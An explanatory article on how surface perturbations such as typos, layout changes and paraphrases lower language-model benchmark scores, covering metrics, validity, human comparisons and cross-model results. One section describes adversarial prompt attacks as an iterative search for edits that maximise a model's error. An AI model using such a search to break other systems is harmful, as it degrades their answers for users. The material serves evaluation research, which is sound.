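# Benchmark accuracy under surface perturbations as a measure of real-world reliability

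## What is a perturbed benchmark, and what is it supposed to show?

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. The questions are usually tidy, with correct spelling, a consistent layout and one wording each, but users type less tidily. For some years researchers have made altered copies of benchmarks, in which a program misspells words, changes the layout or rewords the question without changing the correct answer. Such a change is called a surface perturbation, and the altered copy is a perturbed benchmark. If a model scores lower on the copy, many researchers take this as a sign that the model will be less reliable for ordinary users than its original score suggests, an interpretation that rests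 on several assumptions.

### One question in four forms

Here is an invented school-level question, first clean and then with three surface perturbations.

| Version | What the model receives | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Which gas do plants take in from the air for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Helium | B |
| Typo | Which gas do plnats take in from the air for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Helium | B |
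| New option labels | Which gas do plants take in from the air for photosynthesis? 1. Oxygen 2. Carbon dioxide 3. Nitrogen 4. Helium | 2 |
| Paraphrase | For photosynthesis, what gas do plants absorb from the atmosphere? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Helium | B |

Someone who knows the answer to the clean version will presumably give it to all four, but language models do not always do so. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Llama2-chat (13B), a small model from Meta. Given a passage on calculus and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, the model wrongly answered yes. It gave the same answer when the first letter was capitalised. It correctly answered no when the question mark was also dropped, and when the whole question was in capitals.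 For two paraphrases, it answered yes again. Perturbations can therefore correct a model's answers as well as introduce errors, and any overall fall in accuracy is the net result of both.

### From answers to a robustness drop

An evaluation program scores a model by placing each question in a prompt template (the fixed instructions and layout around every question), sending it to the model and comparing the reply with the stored answer. For multiple-choice questions, the template often includes an instruction to reply with a letter, and the program checks that letter. A model's clean accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly in their original form.

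*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) presents perturbed copies of eight widely used benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). Software edits each question before it reaches the model being tested. Some edits add typos, split or merge words, or insert stray spaces. Others pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. The software also uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write paraphrases.

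They count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of edits. It flagged five, which gives a preservation rate of 99.8%, and three human experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The few failures came from edits that damaged something essential, such as the phrase "greater than". The default typo setting, though, gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, which is surely worse than most people's typing.

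Settings like these differ between studies. Researchers kept writing their own, slightly different versions of the same edits, so nobody could compare their robustness numbers directly. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 ready-made perturbations from IBM, is meant to fix this.

The robustness drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the perturbed copy, in percentage points. When there are several perturbations, their results can be combined in different ways. Suppose a model scores 80% clean, 78% with typos, 77% with padding and 70% with merged words. The average perturbed accuracy is 75%, a drop of 5 points. Romanou and colleagues instead report the drop to the worst perturbation in a group, which would be 10 points if all three were in the same group. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad evaluation known as HELM, is stricter still. It takes the worst result for each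 question, so a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Readers comparing drops across papers need to know which rule each paper used.

### Points, percentages and Cohen's h

The same drop in percentage points is a larger relative loss for a model that started with lower accuracy. A fall from 80% to 76% and a fall from 40% to 36% are both 4 points, but the first model has lost 5% of its accuracy and the second has lost 10%. These percentages are relative drops, calculated by dividing the drop in points by the clean accuracy. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure and called it the performance drop rate. Papers do not always make clear whether a drop is absolute or relative. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) allows "accuracy drop" to mean either an absolute or a percentage difference, so a "20% drop" from 80% could leave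 a model at 60% or 64%.

Ackerman and colleagues had two objections to the relative drop. It is lopsided, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 87.5% while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700%. It is also undefined when the clean score is zero, because the formula divides by that score. Zero scores are not rare, because researchers often compute the relative drop for each question and then average, and a single question scores either 1 or 0. If the model gets the original wrong and some variants right, as in the calculus example, the question is left out of the average. The average then covers only questions the model originally got right, where perturbation can lower the score or leave it unchanged, so it cannot reflect any improvement.

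Their replacement was Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. With clean accuracy p₁ and perturbed accuracy p₂, both written as numbers between 0 and 1,

h = 2 arcsin(√p₂) − 2 arcsin(√p₁).

The value of h is defined for every pair of scores and runs from −π to π, with negative values for a fall. Swapping the two scores changes only the sign. The arcsine stretches the two ends of the scale, so a given gap in points produces a larger h near 0% or 100% than near 50%. This matches how easy the gap is to detect, because accuracy varies less by chance near the ends.

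| Clean → perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 76% | 4 points | 5% | −0.10 |
| 40% → 36% | 4 points | 10% | −0.08 |
| 100% → 80% | 20 points | 20% | −0.93 |
| 80% → 60% | 20 points | 25% | −0.44 |
| 80% → 10% | 70 points | 87.5% | −1.57 |
| 10% → 80% | −70 points | −700% | +1.57 |

The fall from 40% to 36% is twice as serious as the fall from 80% to 76% when measured by relative drop, but slightly less serious when measured by Cohen's h. Both falls have an h between 0.01 and 0.2, which is conventionally labelled "very small". The measures disagree because the relative drop compares the loss with the model's original accuracy, whereas h reflects how easily a statistician could tell the two scores apart. Neither measures the effect on a user, who gets four more wrong answers per hundred in both cases. That is a good reason to keep the plain difference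 in points as the main figure and to give the clean accuracy next to it.

### Ordinary variation and adversarial attacks

People make typos and odd line breaks without meaning to. An adversarial attack, by contrast, is a deliberate search for the input that does most harm. Zhu and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem. Given a question x with correct answer y and a model f, the attacker looks for the change δ, within some permitted set C, that makes the model's loss L as large as possible:

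max over δ in C of L( f(x + δ), y ).

The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. To raise it, the attacker tries an edit, queries the model, keeps the edit if the loss went up, and repeats. Zhu and colleagues attacked the instructions that go with a whole dataset, and finding a single adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the data on average.

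They nevertheless present their attacks as a way to simulate the slips of real users, and they use the term "adversarial prompt" for both attacks and slips. At least 85% of participants in their human study found the altered prompts acceptable, but this doesn't show that users are likely to write them. The search selects misspellings because they break the model, so they are a poor sample of the misspellings people type. The resulting drop in performance estimates the worst that the permitted edits can do, and users should expect a smaller one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tests robustness with a fixed list of mild, natural changes, such as capitalisation and common misspellings. It leaves out attacks because they need many queries that adapt to the model's replies.

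### The origin in CheckList

Researchers had tested language systems on noisy text before 2020, but the biggest influence on the current form of the test was CheckList, a method and toolkit from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) that borrowed in part from software engineering. In metamorphic testing, programmers who do not know the right output for an input check instead that related inputs give suitably related outputs. CheckList's invariance tests apply this idea to text. The tester makes a change that should not affect the label and counts how often the model's prediction changes. One test swapped neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines, so that "thanks" became "thakns". Predictions changed in 5.6% of cases for Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's.

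An invariance test doesn't use correct answers, so its failure rate is not a robustness drop. A classifier that labels every tweet neutral passes every invariance test. A model can also change its answer on a tenth of the questions and show no drop, if the changes correct as many answers as they spoil. To guard against models that pass by ignoring their input, Ribeiro and colleagues used directional tests, in which the edit should move the prediction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. A model that ignores its input will fail when a change in meaning requires a different answer.

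### Construct validity and predictive validity

Whether these numbers bear on real use is a question of validity, a term from psychological testing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced it in 1955 for traits, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. For a perturbed benchmark, the construct is robustness, or how little a model's answers change under perturbations that preserve meaning. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome, here success in real use. A perturbed benchmark could be a fair measure of robustness to typos and still be a poor predictor of success in real use.

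In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested the predictive validity of MedQA, a benchmark of questions from US medical licensing exams. They matched each question with ten real patient records that called for the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the patient cases. For the questions it got right, its accuracy on the matching patients was 29%, so a correct exam answer told researchers almost nothing about whether GPT-4 would get the real case right. The matching was rough, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

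A score can predict success and still be redundant, because stronger models tend to do better at most things and many scores rise together. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, therefore look for incremental validity, which is whether a score adds information beyond indicators of general capability. A drop in accuracy under perturbation would be useful as a forecast only if it improved on predictions made from accuracy on the original benchmark.

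Benchmark authors often leave such questions open. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because agreement between reviewers was only moderate, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

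The scores themselves give further reason for doubt. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than those measuring the same concept.

As part of the remedy, Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to include perturbed versions of questions, and they suggest rewording the problems in GSM8K. Exams for people rarely repeat a question in several phrasings, but models are sensitive to phrasing. This modest use of perturbations makes a score depend less on one arbitrary wording and doesn't require any claim about how users write.

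### The inference from a drop to users

The more ambitious use treats the drop as news about deployment. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* justifies its typo tests as a way to capture performance in practice, and Romanou and colleagues argue that clean benchmarks can overestimate models because real users make mistakes and phrase things differently. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The variant means the same to a person as the original question.
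2. A competent answerer would therefore be unaffected by the change.
3. A drop in accuracy therefore shows a defect in the model.
4. Users will meet that defect.

The starting point is plausible for light edits. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes a software library for testing models, appeals to people's ability to read through typos, and the checks in *Brittlebench* support the claim that the answer nearly always remains recoverable. But a question can become harder even if its answer is still recoverable. The annotators judged whether a question had lost crucial information and did not take the perturbed test. With half the words misspelled, careful people might also make occasional mistakes, and the fair comparison would then be between the model's drop in accuracy and theirs.

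Blaming the model for a change in score also requires ruling out other causes. The scoring program may fail to recognise a correct reply in an unexpected format, or the model may answer differently from one run to the next. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and acknowledge that they cannot separate this randomness from the effect of the perturbation.

How much a defect affects users depends on how often they write in the way the perturbation imitates, whether their requests resemble exam questions, and whether they notice a bad answer and ask again. Comparing two prompts doesn't measure any of these. A one-point drop from something users do in every message could matter more than a large drop from an edit they hardly ever make.

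## If a formatting change does not matter to people, should it count in a test?

Treating a robustness drop as a defect assumes that a perturbed question means the same to a person as the original. Nearly everyone would accept this for formatting, since nobody gets a question wrong because a dash has replaced the colon after "Question". One could conclude from this that a model that does worse after such changes is defective, but also that a test built from them measures something users don't care about.

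### A defect, or an irrelevance?

The normative argument is that if a formatting change makes no difference to a competent reader, it should make none to a competent model. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) states the standard without mentioning people: a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which concerns psychological research on language models, reaches a similar conclusion using test theory. Psychologists sometimes write two interchangeable forms of a test and check that people score alike on both, which they call parallel-forms reliability. If a model's personality profile changes when the response options go from letters to numbers, the test fails this check. The failure shows that the scores are unreliable, but not how much of the problem comes from the model.

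According to the relevance argument, users neither notice nor care about separators and option labels, and few of them type multiple-choice questions into a chat window. A drop in accuracy caused by relabelling the options is therefore weak evidence of how much a model helps them. Typos are more relevant because users do make them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) uses typos generated from the keyboard layouts of different languages and checked by people for realism.

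Both arguments can be right about the same drop in accuracy, since a model may have a real defect that no user ever meets. The normative argument holds only if people are as steady as it assumes, or if there is some other reason to hold models to that standard. The relevance argument does not distinguish between what people notice and what affects them. A company that builds a service on a language model usually wraps each request in its own template, and the template's separators can affect the accuracy users get even though users never see them. A formatting change is therefore relevant if it occurs anywhere between the user and the model, even if people are indifferent to it.

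### How steady people are

Few researchers have given people and models the same altered items. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using three kinds of puzzle. The first asks for analogies between strings of letters, and they altered it by reshuffling the alphabet, which also changes the correct answers. Their alterations to the other two were closer to surface changes. In the story puzzles, the solver reads a story and picks the more analogous of two others. In the grid puzzles, the solver fills the blank in a grid of numbers.

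| Change | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: correct answer listed second instead of first | 78% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| Stories: correct answer paraphrased | 78% → 70% | 86% → 72% |
| Grids: blank moved from the bottom-right corner | 72% → 77% | 81% → 48% |
| Grids: symbols in place of digits | 72% → 70% | 81% → 79% |

Answer order is the cleanest surface change here, and it affected only GPT-4's accuracy, while paraphrasing affected people's accuracy too. Lewis and Mitchell had noticed that the correct story often matched the source story sentence by sentence, so they rewrote it to remove the resemblance. People had apparently been relying on the same superficial cue as GPT-4. There were only 18 stories, so GPT-4's fall after paraphrasing amounts to five answers out of 36, and the model dates from 2023. Moving the blank changes which number is missing, so it is not purely a surface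 change.

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) reports that reordering the word pairs in an analogy lowered the accuracy of strong models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, but did not change people's accuracy. Other changes in presentation affected people and models about equally.

Survey researchers have long documented how the wording and format of a question change people's answers. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, they answer differently when "forbidden" replaces "not allowed", and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, applied five such changes to opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, along with three kinds of misspelling that earlier studies had found people could read through. They asked nine models each version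 50 times. No model matched the human pattern on all five changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly under at least some of the misspellings. Chat models trained further on human ratings tended to react less than their base versions to the wording changes and more to the misspellings. The human results come from older experiments on similar questions, so the comparison supports claims about the direction of an effect better than claims about its size.

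*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes the effects of response order on people as generally modest. In the paper's tests of models, flipping the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Opinion surveys are an imperfect guide to exam questions, because many survey respondents form their opinion only as they answer. Tjuatja and colleagues note that people who are confident in their views are less easily swayed. Someone who knows that plants take in carbon dioxide is presumably harder to sway than someone asked how many of their neighbours share their politics.

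People can also be inconsistent on questions that have better and worse answers. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, and the people averaged 71%. They correctly chose "warmer" when told that the soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, but many failed to choose "colder" when the soup was on the table instead. They also did well at working out where Ali must be standing if he pushes a wagon and it moves, but badly at predicting what happens when he pushes from inside it. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

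Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that errors of this kind don't show that models reason unlike people, since both seem to match patterns. But most of their edits change the question's content, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of separators or typos. And the stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 at 87%, beat the human average but make mistakes less like people's.

Researchers have misjudged what people would do before. An earlier paper assumed that people would do badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another if an irrelevant sentence replaced the instructions, and it took the models' success at this as a sign that they were not reading instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on people. When a remark about Middle English replaced the instructions, people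 scored 0.79 and GPT-4 scored 0.75. The earlier paper was right about misleading instructions, since people told to do a different task did it, while most of the models carried on with the usual one.

The human evidence therefore supports the normative argument for answer order and light misspelling. None of these experiments varied the separators in a template, but it is hard to imagine that affecting people. The argument is weaker for paraphrase. If people lose 8 points when a text is reworded, a model that loses 8 points is no more sensitive to rewording than they are, and a test that counts the whole drop against the model requires perfect consistency. An evaluator may have good reasons to require that, but cannot justify it on the grounds that rewording doesn't matter to people.

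### Why models react

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word like "plants" is often a single token, while "plnats" may break into two or three fragments that rarely occur together. The two strings look nearly alike to a reader, but they give the model different inputs. Rewording a question changes more of its tokens, and *perturber* gives the shift in tokens as one reason why a rephrased question can get a different answer.

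The new tokens may also form a sequence unlike anything common in the training data. Researchers estimate this with perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | all earlier tokens) ),

where P is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

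In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this measure to look for the effect inside ten open models. Earlier work had shown that a small classifier, called a probe, can often tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement the model has just read is true. The researchers altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on each altered set, so unfamiliarity with the altered text could not explain a probe's failure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

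On simple statements, the AUC of the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. It fell more steeply when the researchers asked the model itself whether each statement was true. The decline was about as steep on the exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a correct answer on the clean benchmark did not indicate more robust knowledge.

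This is good evidence that surface changes affect more inside a model than its choice of answer format. It doesn't show that unfamiliar text is the whole cause, because translation weakened the separation between true and false statements without raising perplexity, and subjects with more familiar wording were not reliably more robust. Haller and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their edits, such as the punctuation noise, are unlikely in ordinary use. They chose these edits to push text away from the training data, which is reasonable for studying a mechanism but doesn't give a good estimate of what users will experience.

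Some formats favour particular answers before the model has read any question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, describes how earlier researchers checked for this. They replaced the question with "N/A" and recorded the probability of each answer. Any preference must then come from the template and the examples in it. Models usually favour answers that appear often or last in the examples, and words that are common in the training data.

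In multiple-choice questions, models also favour certain letters and positions. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, can shuffle or reverse the options because researchers have reported that models favour option "A" and options at the end of the list. The preferred position varies. GPT-4 did better when the correct story came first, whereas the models in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* favoured later options.

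Small preferences like these matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Suppose it chooses between B and C based on the difference between two internal scores, m = score(B) − score(C), and a new format changes that difference by d. The answer flips only if d has the opposite sign to m and is larger in size. With m = 0.1, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives B a 52% chance, and d = −0.3 lowers it to 45%, so the model picks C instead. With m = 4, the same change lowers B's chance from 98.2% to 97.6%, and the model still picks B.

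The evidence for this last mechanism is indirect. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and another model grade the answers out of 100. Grades varied less between versions for instructions with higher average grades, and the relationship accounted for 70% of the variance. This fits the idea that models are more consistent where they are more capable. But grades near 100 have little room to vary, so the scale may produce part of the pattern. Some of the rewrites also added vagueness or irrelevant background. Tjuatja and colleagues tested the link with uncertainty more directly, using survey questions, and found no link in seven of nine models.

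In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of each question. A random word such as "banana" lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-nano from 64.7% to 60.3% and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59.1% to 45.9%. A polite word such as "please" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and made no significant difference to Gemini's. The models had to reply with a single token, even to maths problems that normally take several steps. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Perhaps the one-token rule left the models close to guessing, so a stray word could change their answers.

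Some apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring method rather than the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that scores varied much less across paraphrases when a model judge, rather than a rigid scoring rule, decided which answers were correct.

### One format as an arbitrary sample

Models react to format, which is a reason to vary it in a test even when the changes don't matter to people. The same benchmark with a different separator or order of options would have produced a different score. The published score is one of a range of possible scores, and nobody chose its format because it gave the most accurate one.

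Suppose a model scores 78%, 70%, 73% and 71% in four equally sensible formats. If the benchmark uses the 78% format, the other three average 71.3% and the model shows a robustness drop of 6.7 points. If the benchmark uses the 70% format, the other three average 74% and the model shows a gain of 4 points. The same model can therefore show a drop or a gain depending on which format its evaluators call clean.

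This makes it harder to treat the drop as the size of a defect, as the normative argument does. The 8-point spread still violates the standard of consistency, but no format is the natural baseline from which to measure a drop. The exception is a benchmark whose original wording appeared in the training data. The clean format is then a meaningful baseline, and a drop from it may show that the model had memorised the questions.

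Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, give the sampling problem a formal treatment. Most benchmarks, they argue, silently adopt classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. That is a reasonable approximation for people, whose slips are mostly haphazard. Models also make errors that follow from the phrasing, so Jo and Wilson add a term for it:

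φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i, θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on it, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the particular phrasing xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. They define θᵢ so that s averages zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. But a benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, and the same team writes most of the questions in the same style. The shifts may then be in the same direction across the benchmark, and if they are, adding more questions does not average them out.

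Averaging results over many generated phrasings brings the estimate closer to the true score only if those phrasings resemble natural ones more closely than the original did, and nobody knows the full distribution of natural phrasings. Jo and Wilson show that as the number of generated phrasings grows, the average approaches θᵢ + δᵢ, where θᵢ is the true score and δᵢ is the mean shift under the process that wrote them. If a program always produces rather formal rewordings, generating a thousand more only makes the estimate of performance on formal rewordings more precise.

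They therefore treat rewording as a "robustness probe", a check on whether a conclusion holds when the phrasing changes, and they call the true score unknowable. In their experiments with seven small open models, average accuracy on the reworded questions differed from the original score by up to 15 points, in either direction. On a test of causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one in the original wording but lost to it across the rewordings, so the original score alone was a poor reason to choose the smaller model.

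The generator needs checking as well. One sample rewording in their appendix changes "beer" to "bear" in a question asking whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". This may be only a slip in the write-up, but as printed the new question has two correct answers.

The sampling argument is a partial reply to the relevance argument. People who dismiss formatting changes usually still quote the clean score, which also depends on formatting. If another sensible layout reverses the ranking of two models, their customers have reason to care, even if they don't care about layout itself. But the harm in that case is a badly informed choice between models. The spread doesn't show that anyone receives worse answers, because that depends on which formats a service uses. A service with one fixed template exposes its users to one value of s, which could be better or worse than the benchmark's, and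 we can't tell which from a range measured over other templates.

Jo and Wilson advise evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed. Under this approach, whether a separator should count depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If the claim is about what a model knows, the separator is a nuisance, and it makes sense to average over many separators. For a claim about a particular product, the evaluator should use the product's own template and vary what its users vary.

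They also consider the view that a benchmark's main purpose is to predict outcomes such as deployment failures or user satisfaction, regardless of what the score means. They agree that performance in use is the final test, but reply that an explicit theory makes it clearer what a score is predicting. Their experiments compare benchmark scores only with other benchmark scores.

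## How large are the drops, and do better models show smaller ones?

If no format is the natural baseline, a drop measured from one format means little unless it is large or appears in many models. Early reports described very large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitals, spacing and numbering style, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats for the same model on the same task. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) found that rewording a task's instructions could change the ranking of models.

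The 76-point gap between the best and worst formats is an extreme case, so a drop from an ordinary format will usually be smaller. Later studies with more models give a better idea of the usual drop.

### Typical and extreme drops

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. They tested 34 models on every version, then drew 1,000 mixed test sets, each with a randomly chosen wording of every question, to imitate the variety of real phrasing. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on most of the mixed sets, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

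These counts show that the drop is widespread but not how large it is, and Lunardi and colleagues give no overall average. Mean accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. Mean accuracy on the original wording works out at about 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally and 0.55 if each question does, so the average drop could be about one to five percentage points. Six of the 34 models scored at the level of guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so they lower the average drop.

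In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models to try to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They had a language model rewrite questions by either swapping words for synonyms or keeping the words and rearranging the sentence, for example from active to passive.

| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|
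| MMLU (multiple choice, accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension, word overlap with the expected answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (open clinical questions, score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the synonyms also replaced words in the answer options. In one example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", despite instructions to keep technical terms. A student who knew the theory by its usual name might hesitate too, so some of the 7.72 points probably reflect damage to the questions. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to keep the answer intact, the two kinds of change had similar effects.

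Romanou and colleagues applied 15 different edits to multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The table shows the drops, in percentage points, for eight models prompted without worked examples. The last column averages the drops from the most harmful edit in each of four groups.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase | Average of group drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
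| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | −2.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | −3.2 | 11.5 |

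GPT-5 lost about twice as much on average as Claude Opus 4.5, but it ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that allows very little thinking before it answers. Even on clean questions it scored below Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Romanou and colleagues chose the setting because many evaluators use it to save computing costs, and they describe the results as a lower bound on how well GPT-5 does under perturbation. The worst word-level edit lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 10.1) and GPT-5's by 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2). These intervals overlap, and six benchmarks are too few to establish which model is steadier.

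Free paraphrasing hardly affected most of these models, and two of the Llama models improved. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Kostić and colleagues used a different rewriting model and different instructions, and found that rewording had a much larger effect. The size of a paraphrase drop therefore depends partly on how the paraphrases were produced.

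The largest drops need especially careful interpretation. Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by as much as about 21%, which matches the 21.6 points Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Its accuracy halved, from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same edit lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would get roughly a quarter of the questions right, so confusion about the questions can't alone explain a score of 10.7%. Many of the replies presumably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Qwen3 8B had the biggest drop from this edit, from 76.7% to 49.4% with worked examples.

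The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show signs of the same problem. In a separate experiment, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which they couldn't extract an answer. Claude's clean accuracy was then 92.0% instead of 78.6%. Typos, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 points in the main results. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently, so the exclusions may not explain the whole gap.

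On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the errors into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". A human programmer would probably have repaired the name, so this is a real failure, but it has more to do with exact copying than with understanding the task. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the same model gained almost 12 points when the researchers added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal to the prompt.

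Strong models typically lose a few points under mild edits. Claude lost only about 2 points on MMLU from typos, even though the typo setting was unusually heavy. Drops of 20 points or more come from particular combinations of model, edit and output format. Edits can also compound. Applying two in succession lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45 points, and the size of the loss depended on which edit came first.

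### Why rankings seem stable in one study and unstable in another

People choosing between models care about how the models rank as well as how high they score. Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing left the rankings largely intact, while Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. These results are compatible, mainly because the two groups counted different things.

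Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of models and checks whether both tests put the pair in the same order. With no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are fully reversed. All six benchmarks had a τ above 0.9. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so up to 28 pairs could switch order at a τ of 0.9. The 63% from Romanou and colleagues covers only their six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In that figure, a ranking counts as changed if even two neighbouring models swap places. By that rule, the rankings on all of Lunardi's benchmarks might count as changed.

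| Number of models | Pairs | τ after one pair swaps | Swapped pairs at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.87 | fewer than 1 |
| 23 | 253 | 0.99 | about 13 |
| 34 | 561 | 0.996 | 28 |

The models in Lunardi's study were also further apart in average clean accuracy, which ranged from 24% to 87%, so a loss of a few points would not put the best model below the worst. Among the six open-weight models, the three Qwen models were within 6 points of each other and the two largest Llama models were within 2. Adding quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 16.5 points and Qwen3 4B's by only 7.2, so the larger model went from 2.8 points ahead to 6.5 points behind.

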